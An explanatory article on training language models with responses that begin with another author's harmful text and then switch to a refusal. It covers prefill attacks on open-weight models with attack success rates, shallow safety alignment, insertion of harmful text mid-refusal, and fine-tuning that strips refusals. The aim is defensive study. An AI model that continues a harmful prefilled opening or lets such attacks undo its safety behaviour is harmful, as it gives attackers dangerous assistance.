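# Training language models on responses that begin with someone else's words

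## What does it mean to train on a response that someone else began?

Some training examples for language models contain a response with two authors. Suppose a user asks for instructions for breaking into a house. The response starts with "Step 1: Choose", which a different model wrote, then breaks off and continues with "I cannot fulfill your request." People would rarely write a response like this, but developers train on it so that a model becomes more likely to stop when its answer has started badly.

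The first part of such a response is the opening, and the rest is the continuation. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "safety recovery examples" for training examples in which a refusal follows a harmful opening; "recovery example" is the short form. For other purposes, the opening can be the start of a correct solution to a hard problem, or the model's own faulty attempt at a task, which a stronger model then finishes.

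### How a model comes to continue a response

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, a model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. Training on next-token prediction adjusts the model's weights so that the token that came next in the training text gets a higher probability.

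A conversation reaches the model as one long sequence of this kind. A chat template puts markers around each message to show whether it belongs to the system (the developer's standing instructions), the user or the assistant. The last item before the model starts writing is usually a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a widely used software library, explains that models of this type all continue a sequence of tokens, whether or not they have had chat training. The markers show whose turn it is but not who wrote the words in it.

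To prefill is to place text at the start of a model's response before the model generates anything. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, define it as fixing the first *k* tokens of the response. The model then samples from token *k* + 1 onward, based on both the request and the fixed text. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended prefilling to developers for skipping preambles, keeping a character consistent in role-play and forcing formats such as JSON. In a prefill attack, someone supplies a compliant opening to a harmful request, and the model often continues from it. Anyone who runs a model with public weights on their own hardware controls the whole sequence, so they can prefill any response.

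A language model pretrained on web text only continues documents, so developers train it further to make it an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, they keep training it to predict the next token, now on requests paired with written answers. In preference training, they use pairs of answers to the same request and shift the model toward the preferred one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, each answer receives a reward, and the update makes the tokens in high-reward answers more likely. The reward can come from a second model that has learned human preferences, or from an automatic check, such as whether a sum is right. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) contrasts fine-tuning, which teaches a specific response token by token, with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which works on whole responses and indicates which are better.

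Many recent models also write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they give a final answer. An opening can be part of that reasoning, in which case the continuation includes the rest of the reasoning and the answer.

Two more terms come up constantly. Text that the model in training has just sampled is on-policy, and text from any other source is off-policy, even if an earlier version of the same model wrote it. (Usage varies: *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that work on preference training often counts text from the starting version as on-policy.) The other term is KL divergence, a measure of how far two models' predictions differ. For two probability distributions P and Q over the next token *v*, it is

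KL(P‖Q) = Σᵥ P(v) · log( P(v) / Q(v) )

The divergence is zero when the predictions are identical. As an example, if only two tokens are possible, "I" and "Step", a safety-trained model might give them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, while the model it came from gives each 0.5. The divergence is then about 0.37 with natural logarithms. Swapping P and Q gives about 0.51, so the order matters. Qi and colleagues compute the divergence separately at each position of a harmful answer to see how far into a response safety training has changed the model.

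### Loss masking, token by token

The loss is the quantity that training tries to reduce. In next-token prediction, each token adds to it the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave that token. Loss masking leaves chosen tokens out of the sum:

L(θ) = − Σₜ mₜ · log P_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here *x* is the request, *yₜ* is the token at position *t* of the response, θ stands for the model's weights, and *mₜ* is 1 for a token that counts and 0 for one that does not. A masked token still appears to the right of the bar in every later term. The model reads it, but training does not teach the model to produce it. For the burglary example the result looks like this, although real software may split the words differently:

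| Text | Who wrote it | In the loss? | What training teaches at this point |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request | User | No | Nothing directly |
| Marker that opens the assistant's turn | Chat template | No | Nothing directly |
| "Step" | Another model | No | Nothing directly |
| "1:" | Another model | No | Nothing directly |
| "Choose" | Another model | No | Nothing directly |
| "I" | Author of the refusal | Yes | To break off and begin a refusal |
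| "cannot" | Author of the refusal | Yes | To go on with the refusal |
| "fulfill your request." | Author of the refusal | Yes | To complete it |
| Marker that ends the turn | Chat template | Yes | To stop there |

The model predicts each token from the tokens before it. The first prediction that counts toward the loss is "I", right after "Choose", where the response switches from compliance to refusal. Without the mask, training would also make the model more likely to answer a burglary request with "Step 1: Choose", which is the opposite of what the developer wants.

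Ordinary fine-tuning already masks the user's request, because the model has to answer it and doesn't need to learn to predict it. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, which covers a fine-tuning library, describes a setting that restricts the loss to the assistant's messages. That setting alone would not be enough for a recovery example, because the harmful opening is also in the assistant's turn. The mask has to cover everything up to the start of the refusal. One simple way to do this is to store the request and opening together as the prompt and compute the loss only on the refusal.

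Mistakes unrelated to safety can be handled in the same way. *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) fine-tunes a model on responses that consist of a first answer, a critique and a revision. When the first answer is wrong, the loss excludes its tokens, but they remain as context for the critique and revision. Reinforcement learning has no fixed target text to mask, but the update is likewise computed only on the tokens the model wrote after the opening.

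Examples like the burglary one rarely appear in training unless someone builds them, and Qi and colleagues give a reason for each main training method. People who write answers for fine-tuning would find it unnatural to write harmful text and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own responses. Once it reliably begins with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so there is almost no opportunity to penalize what it would have written next.

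### Who writes which part

*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) sorts training methods by who supplies the context and who supplies the target. In standard fine-tuning on a stronger model's output, the stronger model supplies both. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained supplies both, and the reward determines how much each piece counts. Responses with two authors mix these arrangements, commonly in one of three ways.

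| Opening | Continuation | Who chooses the continuation | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful or flawed text from another source | A safe and appropriate answer | A fixed text, or the model itself under a reward | Recovery |
| Start of a correct solution | The rest of a solution | The model itself under a reward | Help with hard problems |
| The model's own first steps | Better next steps | A teacher, usually a stronger model | Correction |

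**Recovery.** With a fixed text, as in the burglary example, the developer decides in advance exactly what the model should say after the harmful opening. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead insert the beginning of another model's reasoning, let the model in training write the remaining reasoning and the answer, and base the reward on the answer. The inserted reasoning leans toward complying with harmful requests and toward refusing harmless ones. Both kinds are counter-aligned prefills, openings that argue for the opposite of the wanted behavior. Because training uses both, a model that refused after every strange opening would lose reward on the harmless requests.

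**Help with hard problems.** Reinforcement learning typically has a model attempt each problem several times and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If all the attempts fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. In *Reuse your FLOPs*, Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) worked on problems that their starting model almost never solved even in 512 attempts. They took one correct solution per problem, cut it off partway, and had the model write the rest. The model's accuracy stayed near zero until the opening included a key idea, such as a useful lemma, and then rose sharply. They therefore cut the solutions at points where the starting model had a reasonable chance of finishing them correctly.

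The "expert" that writes such an opening can be the same model that is being trained. In the main experiments of Setlur and colleagues, the correct solutions came from the starting model, which they sampled until an attempt succeeded. They still treat this text as very off-policy, because a model that succeeds so rarely gives any particular correct solution a very low probability. In their tests, first fine-tuning the model on this text made its later attempts less varied, and training on the text directly during reinforcement learning was often unstable. Using the text only as an opening, with no update on its tokens, avoided both problems.

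In **correction**, the order is reversed, so the model being trained writes first and a stronger model continues. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, had a smaller "student" model start fixing a software bug, then had a stronger model take over after a random number of turns, up to 30. The stronger model wasn't told that another model had taken the earlier steps. In one run, the student spent 29 turns failing to locate the bug; the stronger model then found it, wrote a patch and tested it. Lauffer and colleagues kept only runs whose patch passed all the tests, and masked the student's turns during training. Students trained on these runs fixed 13 to 14% more bugs, in relative terms, than students trained on the stronger model's complete runs, probably because a stronger model working alone seldom gets into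 the kinds of bad situations that a weaker model does.

Li and colleagues query the teacher at every turn for the action it would have taken, including the turns that the student played. The student's own action stays in the history as context, and the teacher's action becomes the training target. The student therefore gets a correction at each step of its opening, whereas Lauffer and colleagues' method trains it only from the handover onward.

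Not every method masks the opening. *InT* (2026) takes a model's wrong solution to a problem, uses a reference solution to find the first wrong step, and replaces that step with a better one. It then fine-tunes the model on the better step and on the model's own steps before it. The argument for including the earlier steps is that fine-tuning changes what the model writes, so the model might otherwise stop producing the openings after which it learned the correction. In one comparison, training with the opening in the loss led to a score of 7.71%, against 2.87% without it. This opening is much safer to imitate than "Step 1: Choose" because it ends before the first error.

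### Where the idea came from

The correction method is the oldest of the three. Research on imitation learning, in which a program learns by copying an expert, had found that small errors lead the learner into situations the expert never demonstrated, where it makes more errors. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) addressed this with DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), in which the learner acts and the expert labels the situations it reaches. The method was tested on a racing game and Super Mario Bros. Text generation has a similar mismatch, since a model trains on correct preceding words but later has to build on its own words. *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues, 2015) reduced the mismatch by sometimes replacing the correct preceding word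 with the model's own guess during training, and doing so more often as training went on. Safety researchers came to the subject by studying attacks. *Bypassing the Safety Training of Open-Source LLMs with Priming Attacks* (Vega, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2023) showed that safety-trained open models would often complete a harmful answer that someone else had started, and Struppek and colleagues credit it as the first demonstration. In 2024 Qi and colleagues fine-tuned a model on responses that begin with a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal.

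## Why do models carry on from an opening they did not write?

Prefill attacks still work on almost every model with public weights. In February 2026, Struppek and colleagues tested 50 such models from six providers, including versions of Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek-R1, Kimi, GLM and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. They used 179 clearly harmful requests, with a focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They tried 23 kinds of opening in five versions each, which gave an attacker 115 tries per request. None of the openings imitated the style of a particular model.

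Two other models judged the answers. One rated how much an answer would help someone cause harm, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the other gave a yes or no. An attack succeeded only if the rating was at least 0.8 and the other judge's verdict was yes. The judges read the request and the continuation but not the opening, so harmful text in the opening could not count as a success by itself.

An attack's success rate is the share of harmful requests for which it obtains a harmful answer. The most effective kind of opening for each model had a success rate of 74% on GLM-4.7 and over 90% on Kimi-K2-Thinking, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-Next Instruct and GPT-OSS. With all 23 kinds available, the rate was close to 100% for nearly every model. Qwen3-Next Thinking was the most resistant, at about 32% with the best kind and 75% with all of them.

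Some models will answer a harmful request without an opening if asked often enough, so Struppek and colleagues also sent each request 115 times with no opening. DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests, so much of its high rate with an opening reflects generally weak safety training. Kimi-K2-Thinking and Qwen3-Next refused far more consistently without an opening, so their harmful answers were mostly due to the opening.

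Within most model families, attacks succeeded about as often on large models as on small ones, and in one family, Qwen3-2507 Thinking, the larger models were easier to attack. The wording of the opening mattered much more than model size. Across six recent models, a generic phrase of agreement succeeded on 19.6% of requests on average, a phrase of agreement that named the subject of the request succeeded on 47.1%, and the most effective kind of opening succeeded on 73.7%.

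Several of the models reason before they answer, and they often wrote harmful instructions in their reasoning and then refused in the final answer. The study counts these cases as successful attacks because the instructions were usually well organized and an attacker could read them, so its success rates are higher than they would be if it counted only final answers. For GPT-OSS, the result also depends on where the opening is placed. The larger GPT-OSS model gave harmful answers to only 25% of requests when the opening was in its reasoning, but to at least 99% when it did no reasoning and the opening was in its answer.

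For comparison, Struppek and colleagues tested models whose weights other people had edited to remove refusals. The edited Qwen3-Next Thinking answered 78.2% of the requests, Qwen3-Next Instruct 91.6% and GPT-OSS 98.3%, which is about the same as when models were prefilled with all 23 kinds of opening. GPT-5.2 then compared pairs of answers for clarity, completeness and depth. It chose the prefilled model's answer in 86.9% of cases for GPT-OSS, but the edited model's answer in 85.8% and 92.2% of cases for the two Qwen models. Nobody checked whether the harmful answers were factually correct, and the requests were general ones that needed little reasoning.

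### Which closed models still accept a prefill

A developer who has published a model's weights cannot switch prefilling off, but a company that runs a closed model on its own servers can. Anthropic used to recommend prefilling to developers but has withdrawn it from its newer models. According to its *Prompting best practices* and its *migration guide* for Claude Fable 5.1, Claude 4.6 models, Claude Mythos Preview and later models reject any request that ends with a partly written assistant message. Earlier models still accept prefills, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which remains on the company's list of current models.

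Anthropic's stated reason is that newer models follow instructions well enough to make most prefills unnecessary. Anthropic doesn't mention attacks, although its list of former uses for prefills includes getting around unnecessary refusals. Developers who want Claude to resume an interrupted response should now quote the unfinished text in the user's message and ask for the rest.

Google has made the same change for Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and all future Gemini models. The first two came out on July 21, 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026). Google's guide to a later model, *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash*, still tells developers to remove prefilled turns. The evidence on OpenAI is weaker because it comes from a user's account, not company policy. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Can the API continue generation exactly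 after the last assistant message*, the user replies that OpenAI's interface always starts a new assistant message instead of continuing an existing one.

These rules stop the opening from reaching the model. They don't change what the model would write if it did get through.

### Safety training mostly changes the first few tokens

Struppek and colleagues attribute the weakness to what Qi and colleagues called shallow safety alignment in 2024. This is safety training that changes a model's behavior mainly over the first few tokens of a response.

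They started from the observation that refusals tend to begin with the same few words. On a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions, the safety-trained chat version of Llama-2-7B began 96.1% of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and a safety-trained version of Google's Gemma-7B began 96.7% with "I am unable".

Qi and colleagues then gave similar openings to the base versions of these models, which had been pretrained but not safety-trained. The table shows the percentage of instructions that led to a harmful response, as judged by GPT-4.

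| Opening | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

With the best of these openings, a base model was almost as safe as a safety-trained one. Without any opening, the safety-trained Llama and Gemma models gave harmful responses 0% and 2.1% of the time. The openings work because web text that starts by declining something usually goes on declining, so a base model can already finish a refusal. Safety training can therefore get nearly all of the visible improvement by making the model start with a few particular words.

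To test whether training takes this shortcut, Qi and colleagues had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo write a harmful answer to each of the 330 instructions. They fed these answers to a base model and its safety-trained version and computed the KL divergence between the two models' predictions at every token. The divergence was high over the first few tokens and much lower after that, so some way into a harmful answer, the safety-trained model predicted nearly the same next tokens as the base model. When they had the safety-trained models continue from the openings of these answers, the ASR rose from near zero to over 50% as the number of harmful tokens in the opening grew.

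The same diagnosis explains attacks that involve no prefill. Some attackers search for text that, when added to the request, makes the model more likely to start with a compliant phrase. Others make sampling more random and generate many responses until one doesn't start with a refusal. In both cases, the attacker needs to influence only the start of the response.

Fine-tuning can also undo safety training quickly. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama chat model on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. The attack success rate was 1.5% before fine-tuning, 22.4% after two updates to the weights, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The model's predictions changed most at the first few tokens of its answers, as would be expected if safety training had mainly affected those tokens.

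These measurements come from small models released in 2023 and 2024. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes the safety training of current models as shallow, but cites Qi and colleagues for this claim. The high attack success rates that Struppek and colleagues reported in 2026 are consistent with shallow safety training but don't directly confirm it, because they judged whole answers and did not compare token probabilities with those of base models.

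### A two-step example

A small calculation makes the problem easier to see. Suppose a model gets the burglary request and only two tokens matter. The first token is either "I", which starts a refusal, or "Step". If it is "Step", the second is either "1:", which goes on with the instructions, or a token that breaks them off. Let *p* be the probability of "Step" and *q* the probability of "1:" after "Step". The probability of a harmful response is then

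P(harmful) = p · q

The numbers in the table are invented. The last column gives the probability of a harmful response when someone else has already written "Step", so *p* becomes 1.

| Model | *p* | *q* | Harmful, without an opening | Harmful, after the opening "Step" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| Trained at the first token only | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.0009 | 0.9 |
| Trained at both tokens | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.1 |

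Lowering *p* to 0.001 makes the second model look very safe, but *q* is still 0.9. If *p* were zero, *q* would have no effect on the responses that the model writes by itself. Ordinary safety tests would barely distinguish the second model from the third, because both give harmful responses less than once in a thousand attempts. After a prefill, the second model is nine times as likely as the third to continue.

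The usual training methods do little to lower *q*, because they rarely give the model a response that begins with "Step". In reinforcement learning, lowering *q* matters less as training succeeds, because a small drop in *q* reduces P(harmful) by only *p* times that drop. As *p* falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.001, the benefit of the same drop in *q* becomes 500 times smaller. Lowering *p* still helps, because *q* remains high.

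The example treats the two steps as separate, but a real network uses the same weights for both. Training it to produce "I" could in principle also make it less likely to continue after "Step". The divergence measurements suggest that this happened only to a limited extent in the Llama and Gemma models.

Models still often continue harmful openings after further training on ordinary refusals. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) further fine-tuned the safety-trained Llama-2 chat model on harmful requests paired with plain refusals, mixed with ordinary helpful examples. Afterwards, an opening of 25 harmful tokens still succeeded on 75.3% of requests, and an opening of 100 tokens succeeded on 84.3%. Training on recovery examples greatly reduced both rates.

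### Why later tokens may contribute little to training

Missing examples cannot be the whole explanation. In direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form of preference training, the preferred answer can be a refusal and the rejected one a complete harmful answer, so the model does train on tokens that come after a harmful start. Yet DPO is also said to leave safety training shallow.

Lyu and colleagues offer an explanation that covers both fine-tuning and DPO, based on what they call autoregressive consistency. This is the tendency of a model that predicts one token at a time to continue in the direction the text has already taken, and it keeps an essay on its topic. They argue that, as a result, the base model in safety training can already predict most of a refusal once it has the first words, so it learns very little from that part.

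The reason is how the loss works. A model computes a raw score, or logit, for each possible token, then converts these scores into probabilities. If it gives the correct token a probability *P*, training pushes that token's logit up with a strength of 1 − *P*. Suppose a base model gives "I" a probability of 0.05 as the first word after the burglary request, so the push is 0.95. After "I cannot fulfill your", it might give "request" a probability of 0.99, so the push is 0.01. The push on the logit for "I" is therefore 95 times as strong as the push on the logit for "request".

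To turn this into a theorem, Lyu and colleagues assume that the base model eventually becomes almost certain of every next token. For each request *x* and response *y* in the safety data, and for any small number ε, there has to be some position *t*_c after which

P_base(yₜ₊₁ | x, y₁, …, yₜ) > 1 − ε

The assumption covers harmful answers as well as refusals. It implies a limit on the gradient, which measures how much a prediction changes when the weights change. Past position *t*_c, the gradient of the next-token probabilities is smaller than C · √(2ε), where C is the largest effect the weights can have on the logits. As ε approaches zero, the gradient does too, and a training step hardly changes the later predictions.

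This first result covers a single update. The theorem extends it to many updates by showing that later tokens remain nearly predictable after each one, so the next update also has little effect on them. The trained model therefore differs from the base model mainly near the start of its responses. However, the updates must be smaller when there are more of them, so the theorem applies only to training that moves the weights a limited total distance. That limit already makes large changes at any position less likely.

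The assumption is also stronger than the data support. Lyu and colleagues measured the probabilities that two base models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, gave to the actual next token in refusals and harmful answers to 256 requests. The average rose sharply after the first few positions, then leveled off at around 0.5, well below 1. They call this a "soft empirical analogue" of the assumption and say that it does not literally verify it. They add that 0.5 is high for ordinary language, where many wordings can express the same thing.

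The gap changes the limit on the gradient, which is about 0.14 · C if ε is 0.01 but C itself if ε is 0.5. A limit of C adds no constraint, because the gradient stays below C at every position anyway. In the example above, a later token with a probability of 0.5 would get a push of 0.5, about half that of the first token. The pushes on later tokens could also add up, because a refusal can be long. The Llama chat model's refusal of a burglary request ran to 325 tokens.

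The conclusion might still hold for a somewhat different reason. Suppose half the refusals in the data continue with "request" and half with "question", and the base model already gives each word a probability of 0.5. Training on each refusal then raises the probability of its own word and lowers that of the other, and on average these changes cancel. They cancel because the base model's predictions match the data, even though it isn't certain of either word. The theorem does not cover this case.

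Some direct evidence indicates that the training signal is uneven. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama chat model on harmful answers, the loss and the size of the gradient were both much larger at the first few tokens than at later ones. They were training a safety-trained model to lose its safety behavior, which is the reverse of the situation in the theorem, but their result shows that the first few tokens can dominate the updates even when the training text is a complete answer.

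*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) had earlier reached a similar conclusion from a different argument. It argues that an early token is part of the context for every later prediction, so many terms of the loss affect how the model processes early tokens, while a late token contributes little beyond its own term. The paper applies this to supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and DPO. But the same would be true of any long training text, whether or not it concerns safety. A language model of this type also uses the same weights at every position, so a strong signal from early tokens does not by itself mean that later predictions stay the same. The argument from predictability is more specific, because it identifies which tokens should contribute little and can be checked against a base model's probabilities.

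### Harmful text in the middle of a refusal

If models simply follow the direction of the text so far, a harmful passage should be able to redirect them at any point. Lyu and colleagues tested this by letting a model refuse for a random number of tokens, inserting a short piece of a harmful answer, and having the model continue. The attack success rate was above 75% for both the Llama-2 chat model and a safety-trained version of Gemma-2-9B. Longer insertions generally raised the rate, but ten tokens were often enough to turn a refusal into a harmful answer.

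This is hard to explain if the first few tokens determine whether a response is safe. The models had begun by refusing, sometimes at length, but the more recent harmful text still had more influence. Lyu and colleagues conclude that a model needs to learn to recover from harmful text anywhere in a response, so they train on responses with harmful text inserted.

Training can also move the point that decides the rest of a response. In *ShallowDefend*, a model learns to write an assessment and then a decision before it replies. The divergence between the trained and untrained versions is spread over the assessment, peaks around the decision and then fades. When the researchers overwrote the decision, the reply became safer or less safe to match. The model continued from a decision it had not made, much as older models continue from an opening they did not write, although training also made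 its replies more resistant to such changes.

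## What does the training objective teach when the two parts have different authors?

In next-token prediction, a model gets the lowest loss by matching frequencies. Suppose that after a certain opening, a share *f* of the training examples go on to refuse and the rest comply, and that the model gives refusal a probability of *q*. Its average loss at that point is

−f · log q − (1 − f) · log(1 − q)

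which is smallest when *q* equals *f*. Nothing in this formula depends on whether refusing is the right thing to do. Joining two authors' text affects the model only by changing what usually follows an opening.

### An opening as evidence about its author

In ordinary text, the same person usually writes both parts, so the opening helps predict the rest by showing what kind of author is writing. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, demonstrated this with an invented encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another set, and a third believed both. Each article consisted of ten statements by a single author, whose type was not given. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles and found that a simple classifier could identify the author's type with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state partway through an article.

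*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives a similar account of chat assistants, in which pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. If chat models still infer who is writing, a compliant opening would be evidence that a compliant character is answering.

An example with invented numbers shows how spliced responses weaken that evidence. One author always complies with harmful requests, another always ends up refusing them, and each writes 1 million responses. The compliant author uses a certain opening 2,000 times and the refusing author uses it 100 times, so a response with that opening is 20 times as likely to come from the compliant author. A refusal follows the opening in 100 of 2,100 cases, or about 5%. A developer then adds 2,100 spliced examples in which the same opening is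 followed by a refusal.

| After the opening | Ordinary responses | Spliced examples | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complies | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Refuses | 100 | 2,100 | 2,200 |
| Share that refuse | 4.8% | 100% | 52.4% |

Half of the examples with this opening are now spliced, and a model that fits the data exactly will refuse after that opening about 52% of the time. The spliced examples make up only about 0.1% of all the data, but they have a large effect because few ordinary examples have this opening.

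A longer harmful opening is normally stronger evidence of a compliant author. If it were 400 times more likely to come from that author, a refusal would follow only 0.25% of the time in the ordinary data. If half of the examples with this opening were spliced, a refusal would follow 50.1% of the time, almost the same as for the shorter opening. This assumes the model has no other way to tell spliced examples from ordinary ones. A real model might notice a change in style, for instance, and learn to refuse mainly after openings that look spliced.

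The 52% figure also applies only to training on fixed text. If the model writes the continuation itself and refusals receive more reward than harmful answers, expected reward increases with the refusal rate and is highest when the model always refuses. Dataset frequencies then no longer set the target, although developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

Some direct evidence indicates that models treat inserted text as information to weigh against what came before. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers interrupted models reasoning about their next move on a grid and added a sentence asserting that the model's second choice was correct. When the model had given its eventual action a probability below 0.7, the added sentence always changed its preferred move to the suggested one. When that probability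 was at least 0.95, the preferred move changed in 62.5% of cases. Comparisons with a neutral sentence indicated that the effect came mainly from the sentence's meaning, not the interruption.

### Pasted and responsive continuations

A continuation is "pasted" if its author chose it without regard to the opening, and "responsive" if its author read the opening and wrote something that follows from it. The refusal in the burglary example is pasted, because "I cannot fulfill your request" would work equally well after almost any harmful opening.

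Scheduled sampling, the 2015 method that sometimes replaces a correct word with the model's own guess, also pastes. The model sees its own guess as context, but its next target is still the next word of the original sentence. Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, worked out what this teaches in the simplest case, a sequence of two symbols. Let P be the true distribution, Q the model, and ε the chance of keeping the real first symbol. The training objective is then

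KL(P(x₁)‖Q(x₁)) + ε · E_{z∼P} KL(P(x₂|z)‖Q(x₂|z)) + (1 − ε) · E_{z∼Q} KL(P(x₂)‖Q(x₂|z))

where *z* is the first symbol that the model sees and E is an average over its possible values. The last term compares the model's prediction with P(x₂), the overall frequency of each second symbol, instead of P(x₂|z). This is because the target comes from a sequence whose real first symbol has been hidden from the model.

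Suppose the data consist of "salt pepper" and "bread butter" in equal numbers. A good model predicts "pepper" after "salt" with certainty. If training always replaces the first word with the model's own guess, half of the sequences that now begin with "salt" really began with "bread", and their target is still "butter". The best prediction after "salt" is then 50% "pepper" and 50% "butter", the same as after "bread", so the model learns to ignore the first word. If training keeps the real first word half the time, the best prediction after "salt" is 75% "pepper" and 25% "butter".

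Yet scheduled sampling worked well in practice. Bengio and colleagues used it in the system that won a 2015 image captioning challenge. On BLEU-4, which measures how many short word sequences a caption shares with human captions, scheduled sampling scored 30.6, against 28.8 for ordinary training. A model that was always fed its own guesses during training scored only 11.2. This low score fits Huszár's analysis, but Bengio and colleagues attribute it to the difficulty of learning from an untrained model's guesses. They also tried replacing words at random and scored 29.2, so part of the gain may have come from noise in general. Huszár suspected that scheduled sampling worked because training stopped before the model reached the faulty optimum.

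*Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of pasting on language models directly. The researchers had a model rewrite 32-token stretches of human text, with the original text resuming after each one. The first human token after a rewritten stretch became very hard to predict. Its negative log-probability rose by 8.7 to 9.6 on average, depending on how the model sampled, compared with 6.4 after a stretch of random tokens. The rewritten text was more disruptive than random tokens because it was fluent and made a different continuation more likely.

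Yuan and colleagues then trained models to predict human text after such stretches, but not to produce the stretches themselves. These models were worse at predicting ordinary text than models trained in the same way with random tokens. In a related test, the researchers replaced single words and varied how well each replacement fitted the text before and after it. Making a replacement fit the earlier text better helped slightly when it also fitted the later text, and did harm when it didn't.

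These results come from small models in pretraining, so applying them to chat models is an inference. Recovery examples are partly meant to teach the model to ignore the opening, since the right answer to a burglary request is the same however the response begins. The model can still adapt its refusal to the request, which remains visible. This training is likely to hurt other responses, such as a half-finished proof, where the rest must depend on the opening. Mixing in ordinary responses should limit the damage, because the model then does best by ignoring an opening only when it is harmful.

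### An expert who sees the learner's mistakes

DAgger, an imitation-learning method from 2010, avoids pasting because the expert responds to the situation the learner has reached. Training begins with the expert's own demonstrations, and each later round adds the expert's new labels to all the earlier data. In some versions, the expert takes some of the actions at first, because an untrained learner can reach situations that a better one would never meet.

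Ross and colleagues compared the guarantees for the two approaches. Let J(π) be the expected total cost of a learner π over *T* steps, with the cost of each step between 0 and 1, and let π* be the expert. If the learner differs from the expert with probability ε in the situations that the expert reaches, plain imitation guarantees only that

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

The square arises because a mistake can happen at any of the *T* steps and can spoil all the steps that remain. The bound for DAgger is

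J(π) ≤ J(π*) + u·T·ε_N + O(1)

Here ε_N is the error rate in the situations that the learners reach over *N* rounds of training, and *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. O(1) is an amount that doesn't grow with *T*. If *T* is 100 and the error rate is 0.1%, the extra cost under plain imitation could be as high as 10. With the same error rate and a *u* of 2, the DAgger bound is 0.2 plus the constant. But ε_N may be the higher of the two error rates, because the situations the learners reach may be harder.

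DAgger's advantage depends on *u*. If a car drifts toward the edge of a track and the expert can steer it back within a few steps, *u* is small. If one mistake sends the car off a cliff, *u* can be as large as *T* and the advantage disappears. For openings, *u* depends on whether whoever writes the continuation can still do well after what the learner has written. *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer* (2026) tested this with language-model agents by having a stronger model take over late in a task, at points where it disagreed most with the weaker one. The stronger model could often still finish the task, and in every environment it did better than the weaker model did from the same points.

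Plain imitation also sometimes does better than the T² bound suggests. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed that the learner's shortfall relative to the expert can grow in proportion to *T* if training uses the log loss, as it does for language models. Their result requires an expert that always acts the same way in the same situation, a learner capable of matching it exactly, and parameters shared across steps. Without shared parameters, the growth is quadratic again. If the expert varies its actions, the growth can be quadratic even with shared parameters, unless mistakes are recoverable in a similar sense. Writers vary their wording, so the linear result doesn't automatically apply to text.

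In practice, the expert's labels still helped in Li and colleagues' software-engineering experiments. With their DAgger-style training, a 4-billion-parameter model solved 27.3% of the problems on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, and an 8-billion-parameter model solved 29.8%. These results were 3.9 and 3.6 percentage points higher than with the best alternative they tried, in which the stronger model scores the tokens that the weaker model writes.

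### When a model's own words count as evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes a problem that remains even if a model imitates an expert perfectly. In its example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other holds a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is opens the right box. The model learns from recordings that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew beforehand. In the recordings, whichever box the expert opens contains the prize. When the model chooses for itself, it can only pick at random, but it still predicts a prize with certainty because it treats its own choice as evidence of where the prize is.

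The right prediction is 50%. To get it, the model has to treat its own action as an intervention, written do(*a*), which gives no information about what came before it. Let θ be the hidden fact, *a* the action and *o* the result. Ordinary inference and inference with an intervention then differ by one factor:

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

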